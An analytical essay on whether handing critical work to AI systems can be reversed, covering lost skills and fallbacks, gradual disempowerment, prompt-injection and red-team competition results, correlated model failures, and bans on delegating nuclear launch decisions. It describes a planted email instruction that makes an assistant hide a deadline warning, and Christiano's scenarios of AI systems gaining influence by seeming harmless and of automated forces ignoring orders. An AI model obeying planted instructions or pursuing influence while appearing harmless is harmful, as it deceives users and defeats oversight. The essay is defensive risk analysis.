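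A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers of securities and makes sure each side pays or delivers what it owes. Suppose one has handed this work to an AI system and dismissed the staff who did it. Rehiring and retraining would take six months. If trading firms start going bankrupt after two days without settlement, the clearing house can't restore its staff in time to recover from a crash of the AI system, however quickly its managers react.

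| Situation | Time to notice and decide | Time to restore | Permanent harm begins | Recovery in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's system crashes | 1 hour | 4 hours | After 12 hours | Yes |
| The hospital's system keeps running but sets wrong doses | 3 days | 4 hours | After 12 hours | No |
| The clearing house's system crashes | 1 hour | 6 months | After 2 days | No |
| The clearing house replaces a system that still works | 1 month | 6 months | Not while the system works | Yes |

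The paper charts don't help with the wrong doses, because for three days nobody knows the hospital needs the charts. The clearing house can withdraw its system safely if it keeps the system running while new staff learn the job. The US Defense Department similarly allowed six months to phase out Claude. But under such a plan, an organisation that suspects its system is misaligned would have to keep relying on it for those six months.

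Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people don't need to fully understand a problem before they intervene, and that automatic limits can act on the first warning signs. Such limits can reduce the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do to almost nothing, but they don't shorten the time needed to train a clerk.

### Stopping a system and replacing it

In the cases of Robodebt, Knight Capital and the 737 MAX, where Premise 4 looked weak, people could manage without the system, so stopping it was most of what had to be done.

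Horizon is closer to the clearing house. Post offices need accounts every day, so the Post Office couldn't just switch Horizon off, even after losing in court. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a limit of the "off switch", because an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative to it.

### Lost skill

The clearing house needed six months because its staff had left, but staff who stay can also lose skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

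Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

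*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind. It also notes that the Polish study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's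 rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise, so they don't rule out a moderate loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The conditions also differed, because the Polish centres were using AI for other patients during the later period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors look harder once they know that AI help has ended permanently.

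Neither study measured how long a doctor with weakened skills would need to regain them, a figure the recoverability test requires. The doctors also kept performing the whole procedure themselves, so clerks who haven't settled a trade for ten years would probably have forgotten much more.

A profession can lose skill through departures alone, even if each remaining member stays as capable as before. Suppose an organisation stops training people for a task and 5 per cent of those who can do it leave each year. It still has 60 per cent of them after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. For most of this decline it could rebuild the team quite quickly, because the remaining experts could teach new staff. Once the last expert has gone, new staff have to learn the job from manuals, which may not have been kept. If firms cut training in anticipation of AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the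 decline could begin before they delegate any work to it.

### Missing fallbacks and chains of systems

Organisations also get rid of fallbacks because an unused fallback looks like waste. A hospital that has had no outage for five years has spent money on paper forms and staff drills that it never needed.

Some fallbacks would fail along with the system they are supposed to replace, as the backup line in the American air traffic network did. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think that asking what an organisation's protections all depend on is more useful than counting them.

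Restoration takes even longer when AI systems rely on one another. If ten systems fail together and each takes three days to restore, ten teams working at the same time can restore them all in three days, but the work takes thirty days if each system needs the previous one running first. If two systems need each other to start, neither will start without outside help. Power companies have this problem because most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so grid operators pay certain stations to stay able to start without it. Operators can plan for this because engineers know which equipment depends on which. A company whose AI agents choose their own tools and call on other companies' agents may not know what its systems depend on.

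Frequent updates can also make a recovery plan useless. Sienicki and Sienicki compare how often an AI system changes in important ways with how long people need to assess and respond to each change. If a company changes its model every three months but takes six months to revise and rehearse its plan, the plan always describes an older system. They add that this mismatch doesn't prove the system is dangerous, since existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour. For example, the hospital can fall back on its paper charts whichever model it has stopped using.

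### People who want to keep the system

Deciding to reverse a delegation can take longer than reversing it if people defend the system, as they did with Robodebt and Horizon. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects something similar on a larger scale. He imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc made up of AI companies, their employees and the many other businesses whose income depends on them. These people could oppose a reversal without being deceived or corrupt, because it would take away their livelihoods.

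Such groups can also influence the institutions that might overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, and gave three reasons why people eventually could not take it back. They would have no other way to get the work done, the AI employees could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly the AI employees, would oppose the change. The first reason applies even to software with no aims, but the other two depend largely on the AI systems aiming to keep their position.

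### Christiano's two endings

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people might lose control without a sudden takeover by a single system.

In Christiano's first scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than at pursuing the goals they care about. A police force can measure complaints and reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety. If it uses AI to improve those figures, the AI may find ways to suppress complaints and hide the force's failures. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the arrangement becomes too complex for them to correct without more AI, which also pursues something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

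In this scenario a whole society faces the hospital's second problem. People can't start restoring anything until they notice the failure, and the figures that would alert them come from the systems that are failing.

In the second ending, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. At first they get it by being useful and looking harmless. If people try to weed them out by giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, they reward skill at seeming harmless. Failures will occasionally occur, such as an automated company running off with its customers' money. But if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to fix the problem thoroughly.

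The result is the correlated automation failure that Christiano describes in a passage Carlsmith quotes. It begins with a war or some other shock, which brings the deadline in the recoverability test closer and also slows restoration. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their largely automated forces do not carry it out. The leaders may then panic and try to respond, but they have to use the same machines to do so.

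Christiano's stories are about what happens if people fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, and that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right. His essay therefore explains how recovery could become impossible, but not how likely that is.

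### Accumulated damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, security breaches and lost jobs. None threatens civilisation by itself, but together they gradually weaken institutions until a fairly modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

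Under the recoverability test, an ordinary shock could become fatal in this way. Suppose a country can repair its power grid within two days of a major failure, and lasting harm begins after five. Over the next decade, AI-driven fraud makes people distrust official messages, and emergency services lose experienced staff. Repairs now take four days, and lasting harm begins after three because fewer people follow instructions about water and shelter. A power failure of the same size would now cause lasting harm before the grid is repaired.

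Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds. She suggests that setting them would require expert judgment, historical comparisons and constant monitoring. Without thresholds, a government can't use her hypothesis to estimate even roughly how many years it has left.

### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are more specific about what people would lose. They make six claims:

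1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
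5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
6. If many do so together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't mistreat too many of them for too long. Its soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to worry about what citizens think, and citizens would have fewer ways to put pressure on it.

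Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, yet politicians are very careful not to offend them. Formal rights can evidently survive long after a group stops being economically necessary, though pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves.

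The fifth claim bears most directly on reversal, because repairing one dependence can create another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

### Conflict and backlash

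Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues cover only half of the process, the feedback that reinforces the danger, in which each loss of influence leads to the next. They say little about the opposite kind, in which losses make people angry and their anger slows or reverses the change.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, since the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions and regulate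 AI differently. He expects the future to branch, with some branches leading to reversal or open conflict.

The criticism fairly describes the emphasis in Kasirzadeh's work and in Kulveit and colleagues', but it is a little too sweeping. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and argue that a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it had any effect. Jedlička acknowledges this but thinks they treat conflict only in passing. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, and expects some states to "really put on the brakes". He thinks the movements will be poorly aimed and, as in the competition argument, that these states will fall behind their rivals.

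Anyone who claims that disempowerment would be irreversible has to show that resistance would fail. The record of smaller delegations is encouraging, since courts, regulators and public criticism eventually forced changes to Robodebt and the 737 MAX.

But a backlash helps with only part of the recoverability test. It can make people notice a problem sooner and decide faster, but it can't retrain the clearing house's staff. If an angry public persuaded a government to ban AI from clearing immediately, the ban would cause the same two-day crisis as a crash. Resistance is most useful early, while the old staff still work there, but that is also when people have the least reason to be angry.

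Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the arrangement it opposed. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee that they will escape one involving AI that thinks better than people do. He accepts that people could lose control permanently.

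His point about differences between countries may be the stronger part of his case. If even one large country keeps people who can clear trades or run a grid without AI, they can teach others. The world would lose these skills permanently only if every large country gave them up, or if something stopped the countries that kept them from teaching the rest.

### When delegation becomes disempowerment

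Even the clearing house, which fails the recoverability test badly, could eventually reverse the delegation, because its new staff would be settling trades after six months. The harm to the firms that went bankrupt would still be permanent.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a much higher bar for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. They also point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. If a society hasn't restored control after fifty years, we still need an explanation of why it couldn't do so in the next fifty.

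Losing skills alone is unlikely to make delegation irreversible. People once learned to settle trades without AI, and their descendants could learn again, though with great difficulty. The loss would be permanent only if something kept people from rebuilding those skills, such as AI systems that defend their position, as in Christiano's second ending, or a government that uses AI to crush opposition.

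Premise 4 is therefore plausible in a modest form. Organisations can delegate work in ways they can't reverse before serious and lasting harm occurs. Skill loss, missing fallbacks and chains of dependence make this more likely. The stronger claim that people could never reverse the delegation needs a further argument about who or what would stop them, and for now that argument rests on scenarios.

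### The last reversible step

If some delegations do become irreversible, there must be a step after which people can no longer recover in time. We can locate that step exactly in a simplified version of the clearing house. Suppose restoring manual settlement takes 100 person-days of work, divided evenly among the trained people available, so 100 people need one day and 50 need two. If firms start to fail after two days, and we ignore the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do, the clearing house can recover in time with 50 people but not with 49. Its position therefore becomes irreversible when the team shrinks from 50 to 49.

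The clerk's departure marks as sharp a change as Yudkowsky's first critical try, which comes when an AI system becomes powerful enough to win. Here, though, the system stays the same and nobody delegates anything new to it. From the day the clerk leaves, the clearing house relies on the system never stopping for more than two days, so operating the system has become a critical try in Carlsmith's broad sense. No harm occurs until the system fails, which may be years later.

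In practice, the point is much less sharp. During a market panic, firms might fail after one day instead of two, and the clearing house would then need 100 people. It would therefore pass the last reversible step for a panic long before the one for an ordinary week. A society with thousands of interdependent systems would have a different last reversible step for every combination of failures.

The clearing house could run a drill by switching the system off on a Saturday and timing how long the team takes to settle a set of practice trades. This would measure the restoration time fairly well, but it wouldn't show how long trading firms could survive without settlement, because finding that out would mean letting some of them fail. It also wouldn't show what happens when the banks' systems are down too. No government could run a similar drill by switching off all the AI in its country for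 a weekend.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of a country's output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show a trend that is now largely invisible. But they measure how much work people have delegated, not how quickly people could take it back. Two countries could have the same figures even if one still trained clerks and the other had closed its last training course for them ten years earlier.

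So people would probably not recognise the last reversible step when they took it. The clearing house could allow for this by keeping 100 trained people when it thinks it needs 50. But the extra 50 would be there for a failure that might never happen, so a manager who had to cut costs would consider cutting them first.

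## Why a well-behaved system in a critical position can still be dangerous

A clearing house that can't settle trades without its AI system is safe only while the system keeps working for its owners. Premise 5 of the delegation argument is that once people have handed over enough authority, disaster no longer requires misalignment. Even if researchers had solved alignment and the system had no aims except its owners', an outsider could trick it into working for him, or it could break down. If other institutions use the same model, their systems could break down on the same day.

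### The confused deputy

Programmers have known since the 1970s that a harmless program can do damage on behalf of someone with no right to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use. To let it save these, Tymshare's engineers had allowed it to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for his notes. He apparently had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

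Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using.

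His remedy works like a key that both identifies a file and allows the holder to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a key to the file he wanted it to use. Since he had no key to the billing file, he could not have passed one on. (Security engineers call such a key a "capability", which has nothing to do with what an AI system is able to do.)

### Why language models are easy to confuse

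An AI agent that handles someone's email is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its user's authority to read, send and delete messages, and it reads text from anyone who knows the address. A stranger can email it a prompt injection to make it use that authority for the stranger's benefit. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from Semgrep, which sells security software, makes the same comparison and recommends Hardy's remedy.

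Unlike Tymshare's compiler, which never treated a customer's file as part of its own program, a language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give some parts priority over others. But this priority is a learned tendency that no other software enforces, and well-chosen text can sometimes override it.

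Outsiders can exploit an AI system in other ways. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data so that the model learns a wrong response before anyone installs it. An attacker who breaks into a supplier can alter a tool or update that customers then install because they trust the supplier. Someone who steals an agent's password can use the agent's access directly.

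Alignment is not enough, even if solving it would include solving prompt injection. A thief with the password can bypass the model, so the model's aims can't stop him. Whether prompt injection counts as an alignment problem is partly a dispute about words. One could say that an agent following a planted instruction is misaligned, at least for the moment, because it is pursuing an aim that its user did not intend.

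### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a competition with AISI in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings. One participant got a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded. Participants eventually got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified. They succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they typed their attacks directly to the agent, and in 27.1 per cent when they hid them in material that the agent read.

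The second competition was harder for the attackers, who also had to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. An instruction planted in a marketing message tells the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

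In this competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between capability and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance, so more capable models were not reliably safer.

Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But the participants couldn't adjust an attack mid-conversation, as a patient attacker might.

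### What has improved in 2026

Developers now report injection tests in their system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September. Each row compares a new model with an older one from the same company. The Anthropic figures are for models that reason before they answer.

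| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's attacks, success on one attempt | Opus 4.8: 0.5% | Opus 5: 0.2% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Attacks on a web-browsing agent, no extra safeguards | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.7% |
| The same browsing attacks, strongest safeguards | Opus 4.8: 0.08% | Opus 5: 0% |
| A larger set of Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
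| OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

Both companies have clearly made progress, but the table can't show which is ahead because their tests differed. Anthropic used 1,130 of Gray Swan's attacks and tested its models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and tested Astra with safeguards on. The last row probably makes Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI trained it against the same automated attacker used in the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

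The safeguards in the browsing test add two checks outside the model. One looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and the other blocks dangerous actions. They make a large difference for some models, such as Mythos 5, which is more capable than Opus 5 in several fields. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time without the safeguards and never with them.

No attack got past Opus 5's safeguards in 129 browsing scenarios. That is an excellent result, but a sample of that size can't rule out a success rate of about 2 per cent in similar scenarios. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

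### A thousand attempts at 0.1 per cent

A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1 per cent, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63 per cent in 1,000 and more than 99 per cent in 5,000. The attacker may not have to make each attempt separately. Anthropic notes that a single instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

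But real attempts are not independent. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer, and 0.54 per cent of them succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, we would expect at least one success on about nine of the tasks. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came on one task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model. One strong attack worked 4.7 per cent of the time, so it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 100 independent attempts, but the actual success rate over 100 attempts was 63 per cent.

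This happens because only some tasks have a weakness. Suppose one agent in ten follows a planted instruction 1 per cent of the time, and the other nine never follow it. The average success rate is 0.1 per cent, as before. An attacker who picks one agent at random and tries 1,000 times now has only about a 10 per cent chance of success, because the agent he picked will probably never follow the instruction. If he tries once on each of 1,000 agents, he still has a 63 per cent chance that at least one will obey. Low rates may therefore protect each company fairly well while giving good odds to an attacker who doesn't care which company he hits.

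Attackers also learn from their failures. VentureBeat reports on a related kind of attack, in which a testing firm tried to talk GPT-5.2 out of its own rules. The firm's success rate rose from 4.3 to 78.5 per cent when it could continue over several turns. However, each attempt on a company also gives it a chance to notice the attack and learn from it. The formula is best used as a warning against treating 0.1 per cent as zero.

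### Malfunctions without an attacker

An AI system can malfunction without an attacker or a hidden aim. Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not eliminate malfunctions, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that a system will never have one.

The argument has the same form as the calculation for repeated attacks, with systems and years in place of attempts. If 1,000 critical systems each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a severe malfunction in a year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one that year. Nobody has measured the real probability, and it surely differs between a power grid and a payroll system. But the argument holds as long as the probability is above zero and people keep using the systems for long enough.

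OpenAI's tests of office work, which deliberately include ambiguous instructions and files that are easy to mix up, provide some evidence on ordinary mistakes. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment, in 3.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls these outcomes misaligned. In some, the agent may have exceeded its instructions, but an agent that pays the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers may just have made a clerical mistake.

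Alignment would still reduce the harm from malfunctions. An honest system would report its errors and say when it was unsure, so people would notice problems sooner. Current models do this imperfectly. When Anthropic reviewed more than a million records from Opus 5's training, it found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

### One fault in many institutions

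A malfunction does more damage when it affects many institutions at once. Suppose each of 40 banks has a 1 per cent chance per year that its payment system fails for a day. If the banks use unrelated systems, one of them fails about every two and a half years, and its customers can use the others. If all 40 use the same model and the fault is in the model, the average number of failures stays the same, but all 40 banks fail together about once a century. Each bank's own risk assessment would give the same 1 per cent in both cases.

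Software that many organisations share has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after just over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

A shared fault in a language model can be harder to see. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. The company began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained, but the same change in a model that advised doctors might have gone unnoticed for longer.

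The two competitions suggest that having institutions use different models protects them less than one might hope. Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, and the attacks worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports shared weaknesses, especially among models from the same developer, and warns of "correlated failures".

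Diversity among models still gives some protection. None of the tested attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so an attack that succeeds against one bank's weak model may fail against another bank's stronger one. These results also concern deliberate attacks, so they are much weaker evidence that models from different companies would fail by accident at the same time.

### Is this just cybersecurity?

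A security engineer might reply that none of this is new. Companies have long had programs with too much authority, staff who fall for fraudulent emails and suppliers who send out bad updates. Companies limit the damage with least privilege (giving each program only the access it needs), segmentation (dividing a network so an intruder in one part can't reach the rest) and manual backup. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, recommends much the same measures to operators of critical infrastructure in response to the AI incidents of 2026. His company sells such services, but the advice is conventional.

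Controls outside an AI system can limit the damage it does when fooled, even if they don't make the model any harder to fool. Suppose a firm's AI system pays 1,000 invoices a day, none above $500. If the invoices arrive by email, an instruction planted in one could make the system send money to a criminal. If the firm's bank accepts payments only to approved suppliers, the same instruction can at worst make the system pay an approved supplier the wrong amount.

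However, the protection makes the agent less useful. If 5 per cent of invoices come from new suppliers and a clerk needs five minutes to check each one, the firm pays for about four hours of the clerk's time a day. A competitor that lets its agent approve new suppliers saves that money until somebody exploits that permission.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend a stricter design that keeps untrusted text from influencing what the agent does. For example, one component could plan every step from the user's request alone, while another reads the emails but can't take any action. This is similar to Hardy's idea, since it keeps the two sources of authority apart. But an agent built this way can't change its plan based on what it reads, so it can't carry out a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks". Much office work consists of following instructions in documents, and the separation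 removes most of the agent's value for that work.

Least privilege also can't remove access that the job requires. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, which was all the attacker wanted in the contract deadline example. CrowdStrike's software needed deep access to computers to protect them, and that access made it possible for the software to crash the whole machine. An AI system that balances a power grid must be able to change how much electricity flows where. Least privilege therefore protects less in more critical positions, because even the minimum access for the task lets a system do more harm.

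Segmentation is better suited to critical positions. A country could divide its grid among separate control systems, so a planted instruction in one region can't black out the others. The operators would give up some efficiency, because no single system could balance supply and demand across the whole country. If every region used the same model, though, the same fault could still appear in all of them. Manual backup deals with that problem, provided somebody notices the fault and the organisation still has people who can do the work.

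Ordinary security also relies on repairing flaws once somebody finds them. Engineers could change the rule that let Tymshare's compiler overwrite the billing file. Developers can train a model to resist a planted instruction, but no line of code guarantees that it will resist the next one. Even conventional repairs are slow in infrastructure. Simonovich describes the problem as "minutes to exploit, months to recover", and doubts that many operators can afford to upgrade everything.

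Firms have managed to live with the risk that someone will fool their employees, who can't be fixed with a line of code any more than a model can. A letter that fools one clerk may not fool another, whereas all copies of a model share the same weaknesses. But a developer can test a model on thousands of fraudulent messages before anyone relies on it, then correct every copy in a day. For routine work with small payments, the model may well become safer than a clerk.

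### How bad it could get

Stix and colleagues call harm that people can contain fairly easily a "deviation". They distinguish it from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

Almost everything that injection and malfunction have caused so far would count as a deviation, but a shared fault in systems that run power grids or settle payments could plausibly reach the bounded level. People would die if hospitals and water supplies lost power for weeks, and the recoverability test shows how a country could become that vulnerable without noticing.

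It is much harder to see how these dangers alone would become permanent. A malfunctioning system doesn't resist repair. Criminals mostly want money, which is worth little in a society that has collapsed. A government at war might want to do lasting damage to its enemy, but other countries would survive and could help rebuild. The clearest exception is a system that directly controls an action that can't be undone, such as launching nuclear weapons, because a single false reading could be enough to trigger it.

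Another possible exception is that a misaligned AI system could plant instructions for well-behaved ones and so use their access. A grid operator could therefore be exposed to another company's misaligned system even if its own was perfectly well-behaved. OpenAI has tested something like this by giving agents a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none, though OpenAI had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.

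Premise 5 is therefore well supported as a claim about severe harm. A system with no aims of its own can cause a disaster, and better alignment would not remove that risk. The premise is much weaker as a claim about permanent catastrophe, because people could usually recover unless they had given the system control over irreversible actions or an adversary kept working to prevent recovery.

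## Forbidding the delegation of particular decisions

An AI system with no aims of its own is most likely to do permanent harm if people have let it control actions that nobody can undo. The policy that follows most directly from the delegation argument is to forbid people to hand over such control. Governments have already adopted or promised some bans of this kind, for decisions as different as launching a nuclear missile and firing a warehouse worker.

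A ban doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a model is. A labour inspector can ask who approved a dismissal without knowing anything about the model that recommended it. A ban also applies before anyone is hurt, whereas Britain's subpostmasters could go to court only after Horizon had harmed them. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still support the same ban, as the common ground between Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* suggests.

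A ban's effect depends on its wording. It has to specify which decision it covers, what a person must do, and what happens to anyone who ignores the ban.

### Nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words. The two rivals are racing to build better AI, but they could agree on this statement without agreeing on anything about the models themselves. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, doesn't define control, and provides for no inspections or penalty.

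France and Britain have promised more, with a policy of keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which includes some of the work that comes before a decision.

The US Congress addressed the same subject in a defence act a month after the Lima meeting. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, as reproduced by AGORA, states that it is US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. This means that people must act for a launch to happen, rather than it following automatically when nobody objects. The section also supports using AI to strengthen the security of early warning networks. It states a policy but sets no penalty for violating it.

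In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies barring these systems from initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

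Four of the six governments have promised not to let machines launch missiles, so these votes don't show that all six want that. The resolution covers whole communication networks as well as the launch decision, and asks states to tell others how they control those networks. The United States also objects to international rules on AI more generally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the U.S. delegation warning that another resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime".

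### Advice that could replace the decision

A president who keeps the sole right to order a launch may still rely on an AI system to explain what the enemy is doing and which responses are available. The Lima statement permits this, and people often follow automated advice even when they have enough information to see that it is wrong. A ban on delegating the decision could therefore leave much of the real authority with the AI system.

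*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested what language models might advise a nuclear-armed state to do in a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crises in which the state had to choose either not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of each crisis five times, with the options in a new order each time.

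The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their answers, but they recommended at least a nuclear threat in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore receive very different recommendations.

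The models' answers also varied with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether models are more warlike than the people they would advise.

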